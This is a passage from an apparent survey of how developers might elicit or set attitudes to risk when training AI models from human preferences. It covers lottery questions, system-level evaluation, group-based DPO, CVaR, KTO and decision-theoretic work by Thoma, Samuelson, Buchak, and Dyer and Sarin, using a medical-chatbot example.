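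They assume that each stakeholder accepts a lottery when its expected utility reaches some fixed level. The answers can then reveal utilities as well as limits. Suppose three versions always give G, M and H respectively, and a stakeholder accepts up to a 10% chance of H when the alternative is G, but only up to 8.2% when it is M. If G has a utility of 1 and H has a utility of 0, the first answer implies that the required level is 0.90. The second implies that 0.918 times the utility of M is also 0.90, so M has a utility of about 0.98.

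This works whenever a stakeholder accepts at least one version with some margin. If every version they accept only just meets the required level, and they reject two or more others, their answers show which mixtures are acceptable but not how bad the unacceptable ones are. That matters when requirements conflict. If a regulator in the example limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58%. Teh and Goldberg propose choosing the mixture that misses the stakeholders' limits by the least overall, with an adjustable parameter that gives extra weight to the largest violations. The developer must set this parameter because the answers don't determine it.

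When the answers are sufficient, the number of questions for each stakeholder grows roughly in proportion to the number of versions. With ten versions, 109 questions were enough to recover a simulated stakeholder's limits exactly. In a test with 1,000 simulated stakeholders in conflicting groups and a maximum of 3,200 questions, asking 80 of them 40 questions each worked best, although this recovered each one's limits only approximately.

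These results assume exact answers. Teh and Goldberg consider this assumption most realistic when an automated test with a fixed passing score decides what is acceptable. They caution that human reviewers may be uncertain near the limit of what they find acceptable. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps if the errors are independent, but not if a reviewer makes the same mistake every time.

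Each version answers every prompt, so a choice between mixtures of versions already includes the trade-offs between prompts and needs no separate linking questions. But the stakeholder has to know how each version behaves across all the prompts it will receive. In the example, a few percentages are enough, because the safety team and the customer care only about average rates. Someone who also cares how harmful the worst replies are would need to see the replies themselves.

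## Judging samples from whole systems

Stated odds don't show a rater what the replies are like. A developer could instead give each rater several replies from each policy and ask which policy is better overall. The rater would then decide how much a bad reply counts against the good ones, so the developer wouldn't need a formula for weighing them.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe a system that writes text as a lottery over everything it might write. Nobody can read all of that, so researchers usually have people judge single texts and combine the judgments into a verdict on the system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that every method of combining them relies on an assumption about the rater.

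One rater may prefer whichever system wins more than half of the comparisons between single texts. Another may prefer the system whose worst text is less bad. In the medical example, the first rater prefers R and the second prefers S, although both rank the three responses the same way.

Most researchers at the time averaged scores from 1 to 5, which assumes expected utility and equal steps between scores. Even when both assumptions hold, rounding can reverse the result. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5, G is worth 5, M is worth 4.5 and H is worth 0, and that a rater rounds up to the next whole number, with 1 as the lowest score. S then averages 5 and R averages 4.8, although their true averages are 4.5 and 4.75. A finer scale would fix the rounding, but one rater could still score everything between 0 and 10 while another scores everything between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest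 giving all raters the same best and worst texts as reference points, which is feasible for translation but not for stories, since good stories differ too much.

### Asking which system is better

Their alternative, system-level probabilistic assessment, has four steps:

1. Draw several prompts, and give each rater one output from each system for each prompt.
2. Ask for the percentage chance that the first system is better than the second.
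3. Optionally, ask the same question with the systems reversed, and exclude raters whose two answers add up to more than 110%.
4. Average the answers and test whether the result differs from 50%.

The method assumes that raters' percentages are right on average and that the chances in the two directions add up to 100%. It doesn't assume that raters maximize expected utility, so a rater may reject any system that ever writes something offensive, even if this violates the independence axiom.

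The percentages express raters' uncertainty about systems they have only partly seen. If the raters had read everything, the method would become a majority vote, because each rater would answer 0 or 100 and the average would be the percentage of raters who prefer the first system.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested it on a human writer and four sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. From smallest to largest, the models were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowdworkers each read 25 short stories, one from the human and one from each model for each of five prompts, without knowing which stories were the human's. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat ada, and the human and davinci to do equally well.

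| Comparison | Expected result | Average stated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babbage against ada | Babbage better | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie against babbage | Curie better | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci against curie | Davinci better | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Ada against human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
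| Human against davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The stated chances matched all five expectations and the ratings matched two. But the comparison favored the new method. Each crowdworker rated only the first story by each writer, while the stated chances drew on all five stories, so some of the advantage may come from the extra reading. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that the rating tests had almost full statistical power for differences of the observed size. That can't be right, since tests with that much power would not have missed two of those differences.

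The experiment also provides little evidence about attitudes toward risk. Larger GPT-3 models write better stories in general, so most sensible ways of weighing good and bad texts would rank the models in the same order. None of the writers combined frequent excellence with rare disasters, as R does.

A second experiment varied the number of examples. The image generator DALL-E received some prompts as written and others with the words in random order, which usually made the images worse. Raters compared the two versions after seeing one, two, four or eight images from each, and believed they were judging eight different systems. The researchers recruited 60 people and kept 29, after excluding those who gave inconsistent percentages or broke other rules.

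Raters were more certain with four images than with two, and slightly more certain with eight. Surprisingly, they were also quite certain after a single image. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think these raters failed to imagine how much one system's images can vary, and they recommend showing at least four examples. An ordinary comparison of two chatbot replies also gives the rater one example from each policy, so raters who are asked about the policies may be just as overconfident.

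The researchers list three limits. Raters may misunderstand probability or skip the reading, and there is no simple way to combine separate judgments of, say, coherence and accuracy. Above all, the method doesn't measure the size of a preference. Everyone may be certain that a new system is better, yet the improvement may be too small to justify its cost. In the medical example, a well-informed rater who prefers R shows only that M is worth less than 0.95, so its value could be 0.94 or 0.50. A developer could narrow this range by asking about a series of systems with different failure rates, as in a price list, but raters would have to notice those differences in the samples they read.

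### Training on comparisons between groups

Some faults are visible only in a group of outputs. If someone asks for a random digit, 7 is as good an answer as 3, but a model that always answers 7 is faulty. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) reports 6 women among 100 images that a popular image generator made for the prompt "doctor", and none among 100 for "engineer". An image of a male engineer isn't a mistake on its own, so comparing single images can't correct the imbalance.

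Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, adapted DPO to learn from preferences between groups. DPO treats the language model itself as a source of rewards:

reward of a response = τ × ln(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the starting model)

Here τ is again the weight of the penalty, and a constant for each prompt cancels out in comparisons. Ordinary DPO puts the rewards of two single responses into the Bradley–Terry formula. The new version compares two groups, A and B, and replaces the reward of a single response with the average reward in a group:

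P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(average reward in B − average reward in A))

The average arises because a language model draws each response in a group independently. The probability of the group is therefore the product of the responses' probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Wang and colleagues divide this sum by the number of responses so that larger groups don't get larger rewards.

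This method therefore still assumes linearity. Suppose a rater who wants variety prefers the group {3, 7} to both {3, 3} and {7, 7}. If a group is worth the average of its members, the first preference implies that 7 has a higher reward than 3, and the second implies the opposite, so no rewards for single digits can fit both.

The training still made models more varied. On 80% of test prompts, a small Llama model trained on about 3,000 comparisons between groups of random numbers spread its answers more evenly than a model trained with ordinary DPO. Another test used images of people in various occupations. The chance that two randomly drawn images for the same occupation showed people of different genders rose from 11% to 28% with DPO and to 35% with groups of six. An even gender split would give 50%.

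These gains don't require a reward for variety, because the rewards capture an imbalance between the winning and losing groups. If the losing groups contain too many 7s, for example, training lowers the reward of 7 and the model gives that answer less often. The researchers had to add a term that rewards the model for reproducing the winning responses, because otherwise it tended to produce numbers outside the requested range.

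For this training, Wang and colleagues constructed varied groups and labeled them as winners, without using anyone's judgments of groups. In a separate test on general instructions, they labeled every group from a large model as better than the corresponding group from a small one. Larger groups helped in that test because a good model can easily lose a comparison of single replies by chance but is less likely to lose on the average of several. Having GPT-4o judge the groups instead removed most of the labeling errors, and groups then had no real advantage over single replies.

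Scoring a group by the average reward of its members treats risk the same way expected utility does. If a rater prefers 20 copies of M to a group of 19 copies of G and one of H, rewards that fit this choice must place M above the break-even point of 0.95. Human judgments of groups could therefore supply the information that comparisons of single replies lack, as long as raters follow expected utility and think of each group as a sample of what one user might get.

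People may instead see a set of outputs as options to choose from. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) note in *T-DIG* that image generators usually return several images so that the user can choose one. One bad image among four does such a user almost no harm, but a bad medical answer does harm if it is the only one the patient gets. A preference between sets that people choose from is therefore different from a preference between lotteries, where chance picks the outcome.

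### What people notice in a group

Later projects have collected human judgments of groups, mostly for images. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,591 judgments from a comparison of five image generators. Raters saw two sets of eight images side by side and chose the more diverse set.

The researchers first tested the task on sets for which they knew the right answer. The results show how much depends on the question:

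| Question | Correct, sets of four | Correct, sets of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named respect, such as color? | 82.5% | 53.3% |

People who weren't told which quality to compare did no better than chance. When the researchers also asked people to count the different kinds in each set before choosing, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%. A developer who wants raters to weigh harmful replies could likewise ask them to count those replies first. The drop in accuracy from four to eight images is a bad sign, though, because raters would need to see much larger samples to catch rare failures.

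Instead of an average, Khanuja and colleagues use a reward that depends on the effective number of distinct images in a set of four, which is 1 for four copies of one image, 2 for two matching pairs and 4 for four unrelated images. A second copy adds nothing, so this reward can represent a preference for variety. They can use it because their language model writes the prompts for all four images together. Human raters scored the finished sets from 1 to 10 for how much they varied in the way a user had requested, and rated the new method's sets more varied than those of competing methods in 64–96% of comparisons. The researchers used these scores to evaluate the method, and an automatic measure of similarity to compute the reward during training.

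Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, come closer to training on human judgments of whole policies. Their users compared groups of routes that a simulated robot took through a house, with each group generated under one setting of priorities such as speed and safety. The researchers inferred each user's priorities from the choices, and other people then judged whether the resulting routes suited the intended scenario. Each design used 100 routes in total:

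| Routes per group | Number of comparisons | Win rate in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 55.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 58.8% |

Users gave better information with half as many answers. But Hwang and colleagues assume that each person's preference is a weighted sum of the priorities, so their method would not detect a dislike of occasional collisions that goes beyond how many happen on average.

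Work on text has mostly relied on judgments of individual replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contributes 31,250 human labels on open-ended questions with many valid answers, but the raters scored one response or compared two. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, train on contrasts between sets of replies, but they form the sets by sorting replies according to their individual labels or scores, so no rater has to judge a set as a whole.

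### Rare failures in small samples

If a policy fails at a rate f, the chance that n independent samples include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Five samples, the number in the story experiment, seldom include a rare failure:

| Failure rate | Chance that five samples include a failure | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

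If each rater reads five replies from R and five from S and assumes they are representative, about 77% of raters see only G from R and prefer R. The other 23% see H at least once, so R appears to fail at least 20% of the time, and they prefer S if M is worth more than 0.80 to them. The split is therefore 77 to 23 whether M is worth 0.90, which makes R better, or 0.98, which makes S better, and adding more raters wouldn't change it.

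Larger samples would better show whether M is worth 0.90 or 0.98. With 100 replies from each policy, about 1% of raters would prefer S if M is worth 0.90, compared with 88% if it is worth 0.98. But at the pace of the story experiment, reading 200 replies would take more than two and a half hours, and medical answers are often longer than those stories.

A careful rater wouldn't take five good replies as proof that a policy never fails, so their verdict depends on their guess about the unseen failure rate as well as their attitude to risk. Two people who dislike H equally may disagree about R because one of them trusts chatbots more. The developer can't separate raters' guesses from their attitudes to risk without asking what failure rate they assume.

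A developer could avoid the guesswork by showing the rater one real reply of each type (G, M and H) and, as in a lottery question, stating how often each policy produces that type. But someone would first have to find the failures and sort the replies by type, and judging whole systems was meant to leave that work to the rater.

### Odds learned from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them from samples. In the experiment, 100 students chose between gambles for real money. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The rest saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing. Each press produced a random outcome from that button's gamble.

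One problem, which resembles the choice between S and R, offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, and 36% of those who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, in the direction Hertwig and colleagues would expect if people who sample give rare events too little weight.

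This is largely because people stopped sampling early. The median was 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button, and 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was bad, people who saw it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the others.

Later studies found a smaller gap. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report the results of a 2018 meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig). In experiments with free sampling, the average gap was 18.7 percentage points for choices between a safe and a risky option, and 7 points for choices between two risky ones. For rare events, with a probability of 5% or less, the average gap was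 13.3 points.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. If they do, a developer could remove it by showing raters more replies. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even when their samples represent those events correctly. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) cites several studies in which a gap remained after researchers removed sampling error. If small samples don't explain the whole gap, even raters who read hundreds of replies might be too lenient toward R.

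People tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight, so lottery questions tend to favor S, whereas samples tend to favor R. If most raters chose S after reading samples, or R after reading the odds, the developer would have stronger evidence than usual, because the raters would have chosen against the bias.

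## Setting the attitude to risk separately

Stated odds tend to push raters toward S and samples toward R, so raters' answers about risk depend partly on the format of the question. Developers could instead use comparisons only for a ranking or a reward, and let a user, developer or regulator choose how cautious the model should be.

Investment firms already let savers choose their level of risk directly. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that describes three model portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, the conservative one would have earned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and the aggressive one 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Savers use these figures to pick a portfolio, and the firm doesn't try to infer their attitude to risk from the companies they like.

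### Following the user or setting a default

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude its developer chose, perhaps from a menu like Schwab's.

The case for proxies is strongest if people care about risk itself. Suppose a cautious client learns that a financial adviser made a bet that could have lost all their retirement savings, but that paid slightly more than a safe investment would have. The client has lost nothing if they value caution only as a means to having money, but if they object to the gamble itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit.

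Copying the user's attitude to risk is hard. Someone who always picks the safest investment will probably have less money at retirement, which may be the outcome they fear most, so a proxy has to decide whether to guard against investment losses or a poor retirement. A proxy can also be cautious about the wrong thing. For example, a self-driving car might speed because its owner hates being late. Someone also has to measure the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust choices between hypothetical lotteries and prefer to ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. A survey of about 22,000 Germans found that this question gives a fairly reliable estimate and predicts behavior in experiments with real payoffs. But a developer can't work out from an answer like "fairly cautious" whether M is worth 0.90 or 0.98.

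A default attitude to risk avoids that measurement. It also reflects developers' shared responsibility for what their systems do. A developer can test a fixed version and publish its record. Compromises include following the user's attitude within limits, or making an agent more cautious with large sums than with restaurant bookings.

A developer still has to choose a default attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes choosing for other people as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know otherwise. For example, a carpool driver whose seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the seatbelts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that depriving people of a good outcome also harms them, and that treating this as less serious than a loss already assumes risk aversion. For example,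 a patient who gets M instead of G leaves with part of the question unanswered, which might delay treatment.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Whoever makes the choice has to turn it into a number that a training algorithm can use. A common option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst share α of outcomes. With α at 100% it is the ordinary average. On a scale where H is worth 0 and G is worth 1, the worst α of R's replies contain all the harmful ones, so for α above 5%

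CVaR of R = 1 − 0.05/α

S always gives M, so its CVaR at every α is the utility of M. If M has utility 0.90, S is better when α is below 50% and R is better when α is above 50%.

Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, built CVaR into learning from comparisons. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run two policies and record which of the two resulting trajectories the rater prefers.
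2. Fit a reward to all the comparisons so far, using a link function that the developer already knows.
3. Use this reward, and a model of the environment, to estimate the CVaR of each policy that could still be the best.
4. Drop the policies that can no longer be the best, and choose the next two to run.

The procedure uses the comparisons in its second step and α in its third. The developer sets α before any rater answers, along with settings such as the number of rounds. The experiments used α values of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If M is worth 0.90, S is the better choice at all four, but no comparison between trajectories could show that 40% describes people better than 60%.

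Caution also slows learning, at least in theory. For CVaR computed on whole trajectories, the upper bound on the algorithm's total shortfall during learning is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. The bound is therefore eight times as large for the worst 5% as for the worst 40%.

Even α doesn't fully specify an attitude to risk, because the developer must also decide whether to apply it to the total or at each step. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each of two fair coin flips that lands heads, and α is 50%. The worst two of the four equally likely outcomes give totals of 0 and 1, so the CVaR is 0.5. A "nested" measure instead applies the 50% at each flip, which counts only the worse result each time and gives 0. A chatbot's reply has hundreds of steps if each word counts as one, so the two measures could give very different results.

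The larger problem is that CVaR averages rewards, so it inherits all the uncertainty about their spacing. Suppose raters choose G over M 80% of the time and M over H 95% of the time, and the developer sets α at 10%. The Bradley–Terry formula and the version with linear scores fit these choices equally well:

| Formula | CVaR of S (value of M) | CVaR of R | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
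| Bradley–Terry | 0.68 | 0.50 | S |
| Linear scores | 0.24 | 0.50 | R |

The same data and the same α lead to opposite decisions, so "average the worst 10%" has no fixed meaning until someone has settled how far apart the outcomes are. With only a ranking, M could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the rule could favor either policy for any α above 5%. At 5% or below, the rule favors S whatever the spacing, because the replies it averages for R are all H.

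Some rules need only a ranking. A developer could order each policy's replies from worst to best and compare the replies at a chosen percentile, since stretching the scale doesn't change which reply is at that percentile. At the 1st percentile, S gives M and R gives H, so S is better. At the 10th, R gives G, so R is better. But the developer still has to choose the percentile, and the result doesn't account for how harmful H is.

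### Fixing a value curve in advance

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, offers a ready-made attitude to risk. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the 1992 version, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 to a typical person and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities, this person would risk losing $100 only for an equal chance of winning at least about $251.

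Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, base a training method on this theory. Raters only label single responses as desirable or undesirable. KTO then adjusts the language model to increase

weight × logistic(β × (reward − reference point))

for desirable responses, with the sign inside the brackets reversed for undesirable ones. The logistic curve replaces Kahneman and Tversky's because theirs made training numerically unstable. β sets how quickly the curve flattens, which Ethayarajh and colleagues describe as the degree of risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. The weights for the two kinds of response stand in for loss aversion.

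The developer chooses all of these numbers. By default both weights are 1, which means no loss aversion. If the dataset has ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weight of 10 to 15 for desirable examples and 1 for undesirable ones, because that range gave the best benchmark results. They suggest tilting the balance toward undesirable examples for tasks such as preventing toxic replies, but the labels don't determine by how much. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, also describes the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data. On a set of mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% with β at 0.1 and 45.0% with β at 0.5. That is a good reason to choose 0.1, but it isn't evidence of whether raters would prefer R to S.

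KTO also leaves out the part of prospect theory that deals with probabilities, because people never see a language model's full distribution. Its "reward" is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing a response and the starting model's. A loss in KTO therefore means that this log ratio falls below the reference point, not that a patient is harmed. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, so the curve may be useful for training even if it doesn't describe anyone's attitude to risk.

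Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine values on such a curve, even if the Bradley–Terry formula holds. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect comparisons, but it moves the responses along the curve. With the Bradley–Terry rewards from the example above and β at 1, M's value on the curve is 0.60 on the scale from H to G if the reference point is at M, and 0.955 if the reference point is five units lower. A developer who ranked policies by their average value on the curve would choose R in one case and S in the other.

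### Doubt about the reward model

Many papers on "risk" or "pessimism" in RLHF address the possibility that the reward model may be wrong, rather than human attitudes toward risk. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, developers often train several reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree about it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that covers the usual ways of doing this:

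effective reward = −τ × ln(average of exp(−reward/τ))

The average is over the rewards that the response might deserve, such as the scores from ten reward models. If eight of them score the response at 2 and two score it at −2, the plain average is 1.2. The effective reward is 1.06 if τ is 10 and −0.46 if τ is 1, and it approaches the worst score, −2, as τ approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to their average minus variance/(2τ).

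For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they note that the two numbers have different roles and needn't match. Removing both minus signs from the formula gives a Bayesian version in which disagreement raises the effective reward, to 1.78 in the example with τ at 1. So a developer chooses both the direction and the size of the adjustment without asking raters about gambles.

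This kind of caution would disappear if the reward models were perfect. All ten scores for each response would agree, the effective reward would equal the true reward, and R would still give the harmful answer 5% of the time. Conversely, a policy that always gives the same answer loses reward when the reward models disagree about that answer, even though its user faces no randomness in what the policy writes.

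The same formula can express an attitude to risk if it averages over a policy's replies instead of over reward models. With G at 1, M at 0.90 and H at 0, R scores 0.92 if τ is 1 and 0.86 if τ is 0.5, so it beats S in the first case and loses in the second. But the reward models' disagreement doesn't show which τ people would want for that purpose. Risk and model error are harder to tell apart when the reward models disagree because an answer really harms some patients and helps others. That spread is a lottery for the patient, and a developer would need to separate it from the models' errors.

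*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" in another sense, applying CVaR to how far a model drifts from its starting point as it writes each word. The experiments test several risk settings, and a stricter setting limits drift whether or not the starting model was safe.

### One user and a million users

A patient who asks a medical question gets one reply, but the company that runs the chatbot may send millions. If a million people ask and their replies vary independently, R will almost certainly produce between 49,000 and 51,000 harmful answers. The company can therefore predict the total quite accurately, even though each patient faces a gamble.

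In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a rescue center that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who must settle 100 such cases at once can save 100 people for certain, or take all the gambles and save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing the gambles looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that a system acting for individual users should be able to share their caution, while one acting for designers or regulators should maximize the average.

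Repetition removes a reason for extra caution, but it doesn't settle the choice between S and R because it doesn't determine the utilities. In the rescue case, everyone agrees that three lives count three times as much as one. But a company that knows R will produce about 50,000 harmful answers and 950,000 excellent ones still has to decide whether that is better than a million cautious ones, which depends on whether M is worth more or less than 0.95.

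Thoma's calculation also requires the cases to be independent, but copies of one model share their flaws. If R's 5% were instead the chance that a hidden flaw makes every answer harmful, the company would face the same gamble as a single patient, but with a million people affected.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued against the idea that repeating a bad gamble makes it good. A colleague refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but offers to take 100 such bets because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson proves that these choices are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would be better off without the last one, so 99 bets are better than 100, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to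 none. Taking 100 bets reduces the chance of losing money, but raises the largest possible loss to $10,000.

Samuelson adds that insurers reduce risk by dividing it among more owners, and that insuring more ships doesn't do this by itself. A chatbot company that gains users is like an insurer that only takes on more ships. Each patient still has a 5% chance of a harmful answer, however many others ask.

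Samuelson acknowledges in a footnote that the condition about every level of wealth matters. Someone might count each dollar below their starting wealth as 2.5 times as important as each dollar above it. To them, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so they refuse it. Two bets are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25, so they accept. This person maximizes expected utility throughout, but does not meet the condition, because they would take a single bet after winning one. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) argues that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) revisits the question of when this happens.

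Thoma answers Samuelson differently, arguing that nobody in the rescue example is inconsistent, because the user who faces one choice and the designer who faces a hundred are different people. But if users follow expected utility and the designer wants to maximize the sum of their utilities, both will prefer the same policy for one question as for a million. The conflict Thoma describes arises when users are more cautious than their utilities alone would make them.

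### Weighting the worse outcomes more

Buchak argues that such extra caution can be rational. Two people may agree on the odds and on how good G, M and H are, yet differ in how they pursue what they value. One wants to be sure of something decent, while the other cares more about the chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory requires both to weight every outcome by its probability, and Buchak sees no reason why rationality should demand that.

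Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, appears in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It still starts from the utility of a policy's worst response and adds each step up in utility, but it weights each step by r(p) instead of p, the chance of reaching that step or a higher one. If r(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of an improvement adds a quarter of the improvement's utility instead of half.

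With this r, R is worth 0.95² = 0.9025. Someone who values M at 0.92 therefore prefers S, although R has the higher expected utility. A developer who assumed expected utility would conclude from that choice that M is worth at least 0.95. The function r is separate from the utilities. It can't be estimated from choices between finished responses, because every p in those choices is 0 or 1, and r leaves both unchanged.

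A defender of expected utility can reply that Buchak describes the cautious person's outcomes incorrectly. If people dislike risk, then a harmful answer from a risky policy is worse for them than the same answer from a riskless one, and expected utility can assign the two different values. This reply makes the theory consistent with the person's caution, but the value of an outcome then depends on the lottery it came from, so a rater who reads H on its own can't report that value either.

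Another reply concerns mixtures. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² values M at exactly 0.9025, so they find S and R equally good. A company that sent half its conversations to each policy would be offering a 47.5% chance of G, a 50% chance of M and a 2.5% chance of H. Under Buchak's formula, this mixture is worth 0.88, less than either policy alone. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, consider this a serious fault. They argue that choosing at random between two equally good options should be just as good as choosing either one. They don't return to expected utility, though, because they think it rules out too many reasonable preferences.

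Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a further difficulty, which Buchak summarizes and answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). Money is itself a gamble over what it will bring, and when it is treated that way, Buchak's theory has trouble explaining some of the cautious choices it was meant to justify. Medical answers are also gambles, since H harms only some of the patients who follow it. Under expected utility, a developer can replace H with the average value of its consequences and get the same result. Under Buchak's theory, that replacement can change the result, so whoever sets r must also decide whether it applies to the replies or to what happens to the patients.

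## Whether strength of preference is the same thing as utility under risk

Suppose a developer could measure how much better a rater finds each response than the next, without mentioning gambles. The rater finds the improvement from the harmful answer H to the cautious answer M nine times as large as the improvement from M to the excellent answer G. That puts M at 0.90 on the scale from H to G. At that value, the gamble R has a higher average than the safe policy S, but the rater would not necessarily choose R.

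That conclusion requires strength of preference to equal the utility that governs choices between lotteries. Strength of preference is how much better one outcome is than another when no chance is involved. If the two are equal, developers can replace questions about gambles with ratings or payments. Otherwise, even perfect ratings might not determine the choice between S and R.

### Strength as one ingredient of a choice

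Economists once hoped to measure utility by introspection. When von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a cardinal utility from gambles, some readers took it for the same quantity, but Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that it was a different one. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a related common fallacy, which is to infer that a person prefers going from B to A more strongly than going from D to C because the first change adds more utility. HET Website's *The Early Debates* likewise warns against treating these utilities as a measure of preference just because they are cardinal.

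*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) illustrates the distinction with a person who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the usual definition this person is risk-averse. But they may value going from none to three as much as going from three to eight. In that case, their strength of preference for three oranges is halfway between those for none and eight. This equals the gamble's average strength of preference, so chance itself has no effect on the choice.

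Dyer and Sarin therefore write utility as a transformation of strength:

utility = g(strength)

If g is a straight line, the person is "relatively risk neutral". If g flattens as strength rises, the person is more cautious than their strengths of preference can explain. One such curve is

g(v) = (1 − exp(−2v)) / (1 − exp(−2))

It leaves H at 0 and G at 1 but lifts M from 0.90 to about 0.965.

| Shape of g | Utility of M | Expected utility of R | Better policy |
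| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.90 | 0.95 | R |
| Curve | 0.965 | 0.95 | S |

Two raters could agree about every strength of preference and still disagree about S and R.

An experimenter can test whether g is curved by finding the outcome halfway between the best and the worst in strength of preference, and comparing it with the certainty equivalent of an even chance of the best and the worst. The two coincide if g is straight. With the curve above, the certainty equivalent lies only 28% of the way up the strength scale, so this person is very cautious.

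The distinction also affects what counts as neutral to risk. Someone who chooses between money gambles by their average payoff looks neutral, but if each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, Dyer and Sarin would call them risk-prone relative to their strength of preference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that many of the newest language models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, treat gambles as purely numerical problems whatever the payoffs are. The researchers consider this especially strong evidence of neutrality if there is no reason to think that extra units become more valuable. On Dyer and Sarin's definition, they would also need to rule out extra units becoming less valuable.

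In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin worked out when utility measures strength of preference. The key assumption is that if an improvement occurs only when some event happens, how much it matters does not depend on what the person gets otherwise. Suppose a coin decides which answer a patient gets, and a developer can replace H with M if it lands heads. The importance of this replacement must not depend on what the patient gets if it lands tails. Someone who values guarantees might violate this assumption by caring more about replacing H when tails already gives a good answer, because the replacement then removes all danger. Dyer and Sarin note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't include this assumption, so a person can follow expected utility and still have a curved g.

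### The case for a single scale

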